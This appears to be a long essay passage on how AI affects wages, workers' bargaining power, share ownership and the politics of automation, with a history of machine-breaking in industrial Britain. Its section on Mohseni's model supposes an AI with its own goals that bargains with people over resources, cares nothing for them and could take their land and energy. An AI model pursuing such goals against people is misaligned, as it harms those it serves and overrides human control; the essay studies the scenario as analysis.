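A job is also more than a set of projects with clear instructions. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train a model for the test.

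Employers can also adopt AI without changing their headcount. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and some took on new ones, such as reviewing what the AI had written.

### Why lists of winners and losers are provisional

Most forecasts of who will win or lose start from an exposure score, which depends on how its makers define exposure. The payroll study's main score is the share of a job's tasks that a language model could help finish in half the time. Suppose Irene, the tax preparer in Dayton, has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for three, such as drafting letters. Another four, such as reading receipts, would also need special software, and the last three need Irene in the room. Her exposure is 30% if only the first three tasks count and 70% if the software tasks count fully. The payroll study counts each software task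 as half a task, which gives 50%.

Other exposure scores use different evidence. The Richmond Fed used one from 2020, which compares job descriptions with patents and predates ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, used records of how people use Claude and found nearly the reverse of the payroll result. Employment held up in exposed occupations, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower, and low-paid and service workers lost the most.

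Age explains some of the disagreement. Edlich and Slok pooled workers of all ages, and the payroll study also found little loss of employment across all ages. Their findings on pay still conflict. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) research note describes another conflict, between a study that found more employment in exposed sectors and one that found less hiring of young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure scores, and with each of them young workers' employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The broad finding about beginners is therefore fairly robust, at least within the ADP sample. The distinction between occupations that AI helps and those it replaces is less robust. For workers aged 22 to 25, the estimated effect of using Claude as a helper was slightly positive with usage data from March 2025 and slightly negative with later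 data, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

The best-known international figures come from the International Monetary Fund. Its economists Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. They expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit.

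A low exposure figure protects a country's workers less than it seems to. If AI can do few of their present tasks, they also have little to gain from using it. The jobs that are exposed may be among the best available. If an Ohio retailer replaces its phone support with AI, a call center in Manila loses the contract, and its staff have to compete with everyone else for other work. In rich countries, too, people who can't get office jobs may compete for work that AI doesn't touch, and workers in less exposed occupations can struggle to find jobs, according to the Richmond Fed's figures. Scores based on language models also leave out work that robots could do. The IMF's estimates date from January 2024, almost two years before the best AI agent could finish one freelance project in forty.

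## Can workers keep bargaining power once AI can do most jobs?

Workers can bargain over pay because employers need their labor. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that if AI could do everything workers do, people would still work and earn wages, but nearly all income would go to the owners of compute.

### Wages when compute can do everything

Restrepo, who developed the task model with Daron Acemoglu, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work by machines that AI controls. Firms still wouldn't automate every job. For example, a perfect AI therapist might use so much compute that hiring a human therapist would be cheaper.

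He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as feeding people, producing energy and doing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. Because the number of people is limited, a growing economy eventually has to use machines for all its bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work.

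Wages then depend on the price of compute. Suppose a program could do the work of Irene, the tax preparer in Dayton, using $20 of compute for each hour she would work. No client would pay her more than $20 an hour, but she could get close to that because hiring her frees the compute for something else. The same cap applies to work that stays entirely human, since firms would automate it if it cost more than the compute.

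Labor's share of income falls toward zero as compute grows, even if nobody's pay falls. Suppose all workers can do as much work as 100 units of compute. With 100 units of compute, labor gets half of all income. With 900 units it gets 10%, and with 9,900 it gets 1%. Total pay is the same in all three cases, and the owners of compute get all the growth.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would stay above their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their work in the AI economy must be worth at least that much. Some trades can still lose, because the argument covers only total wages. It also fails if AI competes with the zone for land or energy, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who predict that wages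 collapse under full automation. In Restrepo's model they don't, because compute stays scarce enough to be worth saving.

Managing AI might not protect people's pay either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which some people coordinate teams of AI workers. In one simulation, the coordinators keep their jobs as AI improves, but their wages fall.

The route to AGI affects how easily workers can act together. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually. If better algorithms are scarce, a trade suddenly loses its wage premium when AI learns its last remaining task, while trades that AI can't yet do earn large temporary premiums. Trades would then have grievances at different times, which would make it harder for them to act together. A general strike would also lose its force. The economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but Restrepo writes that in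 the AGI economy "we would not be missed."

### What the critics dispute

In *Discussion*, a response for the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace every worker. They give the example of sport, where fans pay to see humans struggle. They concede that this may not matter much for growth, since the economy could still expand without automating athletes.

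They also question the assumption that doubling compute and labor doubles output. Rare earth minerals could run short, for example. And as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment, so demand for different goods won't grow in proportion.

Thompson and colleagues' most important objection is that Restrepo measures workers' gains from full automation against a world with no automation, but today's workers already live with some automation and could lose from the rest. Restrepo also assumes competitive markets, in which workers are paid what their work adds. Thompson and colleagues point out that the shareholders of AI firms could gain enough political power to change how pay is set, a possibility Restrepo's model can't address because it leaves out politics.

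Finally, they think compute may not grow fast enough. Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 the best AI scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while the average person scored 62%, but later models have scored far higher. Their point about cost has held up better. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of computer vision halved every year. That would only delay Restrepo's outcome.

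### How much leverage people need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, replaces the competitive market with a negotiation in which people and AI, which has its own goals, divide the world's resources. He asks whether people end up better off than they were before AI, assuming that the AI doesn't care about them at all.

Suppose AI could produce 80% as much without people as with them, which Mohseni calls an independence of 0.8. The AI would then give up at most 20% of all resources to keep human cooperation. In the model, people had all the resources before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. Any deal that gives people between 10% and 20% of resources therefore leaves both sides better off.

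At an independence of 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5%, but people still need 10%, so no deal can satisfy both sides. A deal is possible only if independence is no higher than 0.9, which is 1 minus the share people need.

People's work and institutions also need a minimum share to keep going, because workers have to eat and schools need staff. If that minimum is larger than the share people need to live as well as before, it sets the limit instead. For example, a minimum of 15% would lower the limit to 0.85.

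Staying below the limit only makes a good deal possible. An AI that negotiates much better than people do could offer them just enough to keep them working. If that is 5% of resources, they get half of what they need to be as well off as before, and they accept because having no deal would be worse. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A good deal was possible in 62% of them, but people actually got one without the AI caring about them in only 37%. (These are not probabilities, since he chose the ranges.)

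Workers' bargaining power is limited by how much the AI depends on them, however capable it is. Even a very capable AI has to offer human technicians something if it can't run without them, while a less capable AI that needs no people does not.

People can also gain leverage by threatening damage through a strike, a lawsuit or, at the extreme, a revolt. If independence is 0.95 and people could make the AI lose 8% of its potential output, their combined leverage is 13% (5% plus 8%), more than the 10% they need. But the same strike does proportionally less damage as output grows, and an AI that pays people only to avoid damage would be better off without them.

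### Electricians, chip engineers and a united union

Workers can lose their bargaining power if others can do the same work for less, even when an AI owner needs that work done. Suppose an AI owner needs a data center wired, and two equally good crews can each do the whole job. If one asks for a share of the data center's profits, the other asks for slightly less, and they undercut each other until the winner gets only what it would have had without the deal. Mohseni proves this for any number of identical groups, however badly the AI needs the work. Suppliers keep a share of the gains only if they control a chokepoint, an input that the buyer can't get elsewhere.

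Workers whose skills complement AI can still have little bargaining power. AI can make electricians more valuable, but a data center builder only has to pay them more than they could earn rewiring houses. They can ask for more during a shortage, but this advantage shrinks as new electricians qualify, though licensing slows their entry.

Chip engineers have rare skills, and rival employers bid up their pay. But a chip company can usually replace an engineer who quits, while its customers may be unable to replace its chips. The company therefore controls the supply of those chips, unless its staff act together.

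Memory-chip workers kept their bargaining power in 2026. AI needs huge amounts of memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, dominate the business. Up to 48,000 Samsung workers were about to strike in May when the company agreed to put 10.5% of its chip division's results into bonuses, according to a South Korean news report (박, 2026, *AI 호황에 성과급 눈높이도 '쑥'…메모리 3사 모두 노사갈등*). SK hynix shares 10% of its operating profit with workers, and Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, put the bonus at about 700 million won per employee, or around half a million dollars.

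The Samsung deal also set workers against each other. Some chip staff were due about $402,000 each, a hundred times what workers in the phone and appliance division got, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026). The largest union then shrank from more than 76,000 members to 58,270 and no longer represented a majority of the staff (김, *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*, 2026).

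The government may also limit this kind of leverage. 권 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐*, reports labor ministry guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profit can't be the subject of a labor dispute. Asked about subcontractors' share, the Samsung union's leader said he would consider it in the 2027 talks.

The case fits the chokepoint result, although SK hynix's profit-sharing also gave Samsung's union a precedent. Workers at the chokepoint got a large share of the gains from the AI boom and now have good reason to want it to continue, while colleagues in the same company got almost nothing.

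Mohseni finds a similar split in a computed example where 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. Even with no goodwill from the AI, that group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else already needs a good deal of goodwill at 0.5 to stay better off. But he assumed that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, and the gap at 0.5 disappears without these assumptions.

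### If the other party is the owners

The model assumes an AI with its own goals, and many readers will doubt that one exists. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. The same calculation applies to these owners, who have little reason to share with the rest if their machines need few workers.

Some of his assumptions fit owners less well. His bleakest result, that AI must care almost perfectly about people, depends on the assumption that more resources always help achieve its goals. Some owners may want unlimited power, but others will be content with a few houses and a foundation. When he dropped this assumption, no combination of settings required near-perfect care.

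Competition among owners also helps people, but only up to a point. At an independence of 0.95, rival owners would bid no more than 5% of resources for human cooperation, because it isn't worth more to any of them. The model assumes that independence rises as AI improves, but if new tasks for people keep appearing, independence may never reach the limit.

### Would comparative advantage keep people in work?

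The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, which means that everyone does the work they give up least to do. In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines a unit of compute that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute for medicine would waste $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

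The argument holds while compute is scarce. Suppose the supply grows until the best remaining use of that unit is worth only $500. AI doctors are then worth running at $500 an hour, and a human doctor who does a fifth as much can charge at most $100. Smith replies that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for AI, so its price will stay high. Restrepo expects the price to settle at a constant level, which would leave wages positive but flat.

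*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage also doesn't predict how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. Smith accepts that this is a danger if AI and people compete for the same resource. Horses were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but the land and labor needed to keep them had better uses. He worries that AI could displace people in the same way by bidding up the price of energy, and he now favors limits on data centers.

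### Will customers pay extra for a human?

Customers may prefer human workers to AI. Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that spending will move to a "relational sector", where the human is part of what customers are buying. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans.

People who spent their own money behaved differently. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design computer games with an AI coding agent, then sold these games alongside ones that AI designed alone. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Professional designers' games also lost to the AI's in a later study. Telling buyers whether a person or the AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. Both amateurs and professionals had expected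 to beat the AI, so creative workers may be slow to organize against it.

A game is a product, however, so the result may not carry over to a nurse or a priest. The law can also protect some jobs by requiring a licensed human to take responsibility. But carers are numerous and can undercut each other, so the chokepoint result applies to them too. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), a premium for human care might not reach the women, migrants and low-paid workers who do most of it.

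### Would abundance make leverage unnecessary?

If AI makes goods very cheap, people may not need much leverage. If productivity is 100 instead of 10, they need only 1% of resources to live as well as before. A deal that is good for them then remains possible until independence reaches 0.99, provided that 1% also keeps their work and institutions going. Owners who cared even a little about other people might give them that much anyway.

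Mohseni agrees that growth makes it cheap to satisfy people, but says this gives an indifferent AI or owner no reason to satisfy them. He also accepts that people would lose nothing if AI could achieve all its goals without taking what they have. He doubts that AI would leave their resources alone, because people need land, food and energy, and an AI with open-ended goals could always use more of them.

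## Who gains from AI by owning shares, land or supplies?

People who can't get part of AI's gains by working may still get some by owning shares, land or a business that supplies the industry. More than half of American families own some stock, but most of those families own so little that they would lose more from a modest pay cut than they would gain from a boom in AI shares.

### From founders to pension savers

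The founders of AI companies often have both a large stake and control. Many of their employees are paid partly in shares. An engineer whose shares are worth ten times her salary depends more on the company's value than on what engineers earn, and the shares would protect her financially if AI eventually learned to do her job. She has good reason to side with the owners over taxes, even though she has no say in running the company.

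Large outside investors come next. Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round included the Qatar Investment Authority, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore. GIC and the Qatari fund are sovereign wealth funds, investment funds owned by a state. How much their profits help ordinary people depends on the government. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Norwegians, unlike Qataris, can vote out a government that spends the money badly.

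Pension savers also differ in how much they gain. Ontario's teachers get pensions based on their salaries, so a good year for Anthropic barely changes what a retired teacher receives. An American with a 401(k) gains or loses directly, because the value of that retirement account rises and falls with the market.

### How much of Anthropic the public bought

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, 2026, in the largest such sale ever. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the offer at 980 million shares for $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares in total, so the offer covered only about 5% of the company.

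Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for retail investors, meaning ordinary people buying for themselves, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), so they could get at most about 1% of the company this way. Anthropic's value rose by around $255 billion on the first day. Buyers in the offer gained about $14 billion of that, while existing shareholders, including Amazon and Google, gained the other $240 billion or so. Anyone who bought when trading opened, at $111.50, was down 13% by the close.

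Most people's retirement savings held no Anthropic shares. Many savers use funds that copy the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the index did not yet include Anthropic or SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Their stake in AI came mostly through older companies such as Microsoft, then worth $3.8 trillion, and Nvidia, worth $3.6 trillion.

### Who owns American shares

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys family finances every three years. In 2022, 58% of families owned stock, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but the typical holding in the bottom half was only $12,600 (Beren, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*, 2026). By the 2025 survey, the share of families owning stocks directly had fallen from 21% to 19%, while their typical holding had risen 83% to $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, 2026).

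The richest tenth of families own 88% of the stock that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*. That figure somewhat overstates how concentrated ownership is, because the middle class keeps much of its stock in retirement accounts. The top 1% own 88 times as much stock as the entire bottom half, according to Duprey (2026), in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*. Since the bottom half contains fifty times as many families, the average family in the top 1% owns about 4,400 times as much stock as the average family in the bottom half.

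Total wealth, including houses, is spread a little more evenly. The top 1% hold 32.5% of it, the highest share since the Fed's records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3%, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

Families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families lost wealth between 2022 and 2025. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) credits steady stock market gains for the older families' wealth. Retired shareholders have no wages for AI to cut. Entry-level office workers, who seem to have lost the most from AI so far, are also the least likely to have savings that benefit from it.

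The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7% after inflation while average income fell 6%, because families near the top earned less. Income inequality therefore narrowed slightly, even as a stock boom raised the median wealth of the richest tenth by 31%, to $3.6 million. People could easily reach opposite conclusions about who is gaining from the AI boom depending on whether they look at income or wealth.

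### A pay cut against a portfolio

A household that earns $70,000 a year in wages and owns $100,000 in shares would lose $7,000 a year if AI permanently cut its pay by 10%. Under a common rule of thumb for retirement, savers can spend about 4% of their savings each year without running out. To replace the lost pay at that rate, the household's shares would have to rise by $175,000, or 175%. A household with the same wages and $2 million in shares would need a rise of less than 9%.

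| Shares held | Rise needed to cover a 10% cut to a $70,000 wage | Extra yearly income if shares rise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $12,600 (typical in the bottom half, 2022) | 1,389% | $151 |
| $30,000 (typical direct holding, 2025) | 583% | $360 |
| $100,000 | 175% | $1,200 |
| $2 million | 8.75% | $24,000 |

A 30% rise would be an excellent result for most shareholders, but for the household with $100,000 it would make up for a pay cut of less than 2%.

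Whether gains on shares make up for lower pay depends partly on age. A worker who plans to retire in five years loses only $35,000 from the same pay cut, so a 35% rise on $100,000 of shares covers it. A 25-year-old has forty years of lower pay ahead and probably owns few shares. A shareholder whose pay AI raises, such as an electrician in a busy data center region, gains from both.

### When AI shares fall

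AI shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Savers' balances therefore depend partly on elections and on local fights over where data centers go.

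Anthropic went ahead with its listing two weeks later. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4.

American households were unusually exposed to such swings. Stocks made up a record 33% of their wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Rich families own most of the stock, but a retiree who has to sell shares to pay the rent can't wait for prices to recover.

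Owning shares protects a worker if AI replaces workers and makes its owners rich, because her shares rise in value as her pay falls. But AI companies could compete so fiercely that they charge little more than their costs. AI would then be cheap enough to replace her but earn too little profit to raise the value of her shares.

### Suppliers, power companies and land

Chip and memory makers sell to rival AI companies, so they gain whichever one wins. In July 2026 the memory maker SK hynix raised $26.5 billion in a share sale, the third-largest ever after those of Anthropic and SpaceX. Suppliers lose if the whole industry slows down, which gives them more reason than any single lab to oppose a pause. (That may be part of why Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes new AI laws.)

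In much of the United States, electric utilities gain by building, because state regulators let them charge customers enough to cover their costs plus a set return on the money they have invested. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and a power station for new data centers, its shareholders put up half, and regulators allow them a 10% return. The shareholders earn $50 million a year. If the data centers pay the whole bill, other customers lose nothing. If the regulators spread the cost over everyone, or a data center closes early, households pay for the utility's profit, so shareholders can gain from a data center that leaves other customers worse off.

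A farmer who sells a field to a data center company gets paid once and has no further stake in AI, while one who leases the field keeps a stake. Landowners who held railway shares in nineteenth-century Britain kept a stake in the railways in a similar way. The neighbors live with the noise and power lines and usually get nothing, unless the local government taxes the project.

Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, taxes the computers inside them and uses the money to keep homeowners' property taxes lower. Homeowners there benefit from AI even if they never use it. But the taxable value of computers drops quickly as they age, so the revenue lasts only if the companies keep buying new ones. A county that pays its teachers with this money may find it hard to refuse the next data center. Places that offered tax breaks to attract the industry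 have less to lose, since their residents gain less.

### Firms that sell AI and firms that use it

Most companies buy AI rather than sell it, and their interests differ from those of their suppliers. A bank wants cheap AI and several suppliers to choose from. A model maker wants to charge more and may compete with its customers, as the software company does with Irene, the tax preparer in Dayton. A fund that owns shares in both the bank and the model maker gains little when the model maker overcharges the bank.

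Using AI doesn't guarantee higher profits. Suppose three grocery chains each save $100 million a year by automating their warehouses. If they compete hard, they will cut prices until shoppers get most of the savings. If only one chain automates, it can keep most of its savings, because it needs to charge only slightly less than rivals whose costs haven't fallen.

Workers' pay also depends on how widely firms automate. *AI’s impact depends on which firms adopt it*, a column by a London Business School economist, reports that some American manufacturers adopt robots at six times the rate of others in the same industry. When only the leading firms automate further, they widen their lead and take more of the income as profit, so labor's share falls and most workers don't get a raise. When the lagging firms catch up, both wages across the industry and labor's share rise.

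The least productive firms pay the least, and their pay sets a floor for everyone else. Suppose the least productive grocer can afford $18 an hour and better-run rivals pay $20 to keep their staff. If new software lets that grocer pay $20, the others may have to offer $22.

Companies that sell AI have a reason to want lagging firms to adopt it, because each one is another customer. This puts them on the same side as grocery workers and against the leading grocer's shareholders. The shared interest with workers depends on lagging firms still needing staff after they automate. A grocer that replaces its whole staff no longer competes for workers, so it does nothing to hold up their pay.

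### One person, one vote or one dollar, one vote

Firms decide whether to automate, but governments can speed up or slow down automation with taxes and rules. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) work out how much automation people would choose if they could vote on it. In their model, a household's preference depends on how much of its income comes from wages and how much from capital, such as dividends and rent.

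In an illustrative example, an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60 and owners get $40. Automation raises output to $105 but cuts labor's share from 60% to 55%. Wages fall nearly 4% to $57.75, and capital income rises 18% to $47.25. Households that get more than about 17% of their income from capital gain, and those that get less lose. If everyone owned capital in proportion to their wages, every household would get 40% of its income from capital and gain 5%. If most households get only 5% of their income from capital, most lose almost 3%.

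Jacobs and Zamparelli use the median voter theorem to predict what voters with these preferences would choose. If voters can be lined up by how much automation they want, the middle voter's choice wins, because a majority prefers it to any other. When wealth is more concentrated than wages, as in the United States, the middle voter lives mostly on her wage. Giving each person one vote therefore produces less automation than would maximize output.

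If each dollar of wealth had a vote instead, a rich person would cast the deciding vote and might want too much automation. Suppose the economy in the example can produce at most $105, and further automation would lower output to $104 and labor's share to 50%. Capital income would still rise by 10%, to $52, so people who live on capital would vote for the automation even though it made the country poorer.

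The gap between the two systems widens as wealth becomes more concentrated. When Jacobs and Zamparelli calibrate the model to US data, changing only who decides shifts the labor share substantially. They also find that under plausible conditions a competitive market automates more than is best for society overall, so the middle voter isn't necessarily wrong to resist.

But blocking automation altogether could be very costly. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises total output, total consumption and even the total wage bill, while low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without it. Those households would have reason to vote for a tax that stopped automation, but in the model such a tax lowers total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by 39%. Owners could therefore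 afford to compensate the losers, for example through public dividends.

Real elections differ from the voting model because nobody votes on automation by itself, many voters don't know whether AI will help or hurt them, and money influences politics even where every citizen has one vote. Actual governments therefore probably fall somewhere between the two systems.

The conflict may also grow over time. Jacobs (2025), in *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labor share*, argues that automation moves income to wealthy households, which save more of it, and that their savings lower interest rates, which leads firms to automate more. For example, a $1 million machine that replaces a $60,000-a-year worker costs $80,000 a year in interest at 8% and $50,000 at 5%, so a firm would buy it only at the lower rate. Heavy borrowing to build data centers raises interest rates, so this loop may be weak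 while the building boom lasts. If it does take hold, the middle voter will depend even more on her wage as rich households gain more from replacing her.

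## Who sided with the factory owners in industrial Britain?

Between about 1780 and 1850, Britain's mill owners had supporters and opponents in every class, and several groups changed sides. The weavers who made cotton cloth at home on hand looms lost the most, although they had prospered from the first machines.

### The weavers' rise and fall

Cotton workers spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by around 1795. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but not afterwards, because the cheap yarn created more work for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. Their work complemented the spinning machines, so they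 had good reason to want more of those machines.

Weavers' pay then collapsed while factory pay hardly moved. The figures are in old pence, 240 to the pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 | 124 |

Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the fall in hand-loom weavers' wages on the power loom, which wove cloth in factories. But the power loom can't explain the early part of the fall. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers, and the first power looms were hardly faster than hand looms. War had closed foreign markets, and almost anyone could become a weaver, so newcomers kept arriving and weavers undercut each other. Power looms probably did their worst damage later, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

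David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told his fellow MPs in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Nobody knows exactly why, but he had served on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all of labor's work, there would be no demand for labor. Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI is less bleak, since people in it still earn wages.

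The historian E. P. Thompson thought pay was only part of what the weavers lost. A man who wove at home chose his own hours and worked beside his family, but in a mill he became a "hand". Tens of thousands kept weaving at home even after factory work paid better. Factory jobs were also scarce for them, because weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820 and preferred women and children, who were cheaper.

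The mills also brought more work to engineers, who built and repaired the machines, and to merchants, who sold the cloth abroad. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% thirty years later. Factory spinners depended on the machines too but were not loyal to the owners. Their strikes in the 1820s led mill owners to ask the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that would need less skill to run.

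### Parliament's answer to the weavers

In 1808 a minister, George Rose, proposed a minimum rate of pay for cotton weavers. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Rose said that the weavers' employers agreed to it. Sir Robert Peel, a rich cotton manufacturer, doubted that many did, and argued that employers would dismiss workers if the law raised their pay. Rose withdrew the proposal.

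Some masters did join the weavers. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, from 1811, lists Scottish landowners, manufacturers and merchants among those who asked Parliament for relief. A Commons committee turned them down on the grounds that there should be "no interference of the legislature with the freedom of trade". This freedom was unequal, since the law stopped workers from bargaining together while the government let factory owners agree not to hire anyone who had quit another mill in the area.

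Machine-breaking began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The knitters rented their frames from their employers and worked at home, so the frames were scattered around the villages. According to the Victorian Web, the damage by February 1812 came to about a thousand machines, worth between £6,000 and £10,000. The attackers called themselves followers of an imaginary Ned Ludd. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job. Some of their grievances were about pay. A letter reproduced in Randall's *Engines of Mischief* complains that a Mr. Lewis paid his machine workers too little and threatens to burn the places that had such machines.

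Local magistrates asked for troops. Luddite Bicentenary (2012), a website that transcribes documents from the time, has a letter of February 1812 in which a Yorkshire magistrate asks for 100 infantry in addition to two troops of cavalry. That month the government asked Parliament to make frame-breaking punishable by death. Opponents pointed out that nobody had yet been convicted under the existing law, which carried 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. They also argued that witnesses would be even less willing to come forward if a neighbor might hang. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records that the bill passed its second reading by 94 votes to 17.

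One MP in that debate wanted to change the knitters' incentives instead. He had heard that many knitters who rented frames were helping the people who broke them, so he suggested making each tenant liable for the value of his frame, which would give him "an interest in its preservation". Parliament chose the death penalty. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812* notes, however, that judges seem to have relied on older laws for the death sentences of these years.

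Weavers increasingly asked for the vote as well as for better wages. In August 1819 soldiers broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who wanted political reform, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

In 1835 a Commons committee finally recommended a minimum wage for weavers. One weaver's weekly pay had fallen from about 26 shillings in 1797 to 5s 6d in 1834. The government still opposed a minimum wage, and the weavers never got one. According to Hansard, their spokesman, John Maxwell, complained that other trades' unions kept weavers out because they feared newcomers would lower their pay. Trades that AI hasn't reached could likewise refuse workers whom AI displaces.

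### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm workers used to spend much of the winter threshing (beating grain loose from its husks), which could provide half of their winter income. Threshing machines took that work away. The Swing riots of 1830 were England's largest wave of unrest ever, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines before the riots, and compared this with records of unrest from 1830 to 1832. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a known machine and 13.6% in the rest.

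This comparison could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines in places where they expected trouble. So Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and, in 1830, more riots, although they had not had more riots before then.

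By this method, each machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is hard to believe, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to poor records of the machines. Advertisements showed a threshing machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. The study is therefore better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many they caused. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots.

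The link between farm machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where displaced farm workers could more easily find other work. Factory owners may therefore have reduced resistance to farm machines by hiring. AI owners can't count on the same effect if the people AI displaces struggle to find other jobs.

It's unclear whether the riots kept machines out. A 2017 version of the study reported that technology adoption slowed for decades in the areas that rioted, but the published article's conclusions omit this finding.

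### Landowners and the working day

Factory workers had more success asking for shorter hours, partly because they had allies among the landowners who dominated Parliament. Acemoglu and Johnson observe that for most of the nineteenth century factory owners clashed with workers more directly than the aristocracy did. A landowner could vote to shorten the day in a cotton mill and lose little, since the factory laws did not cover his farm workers.

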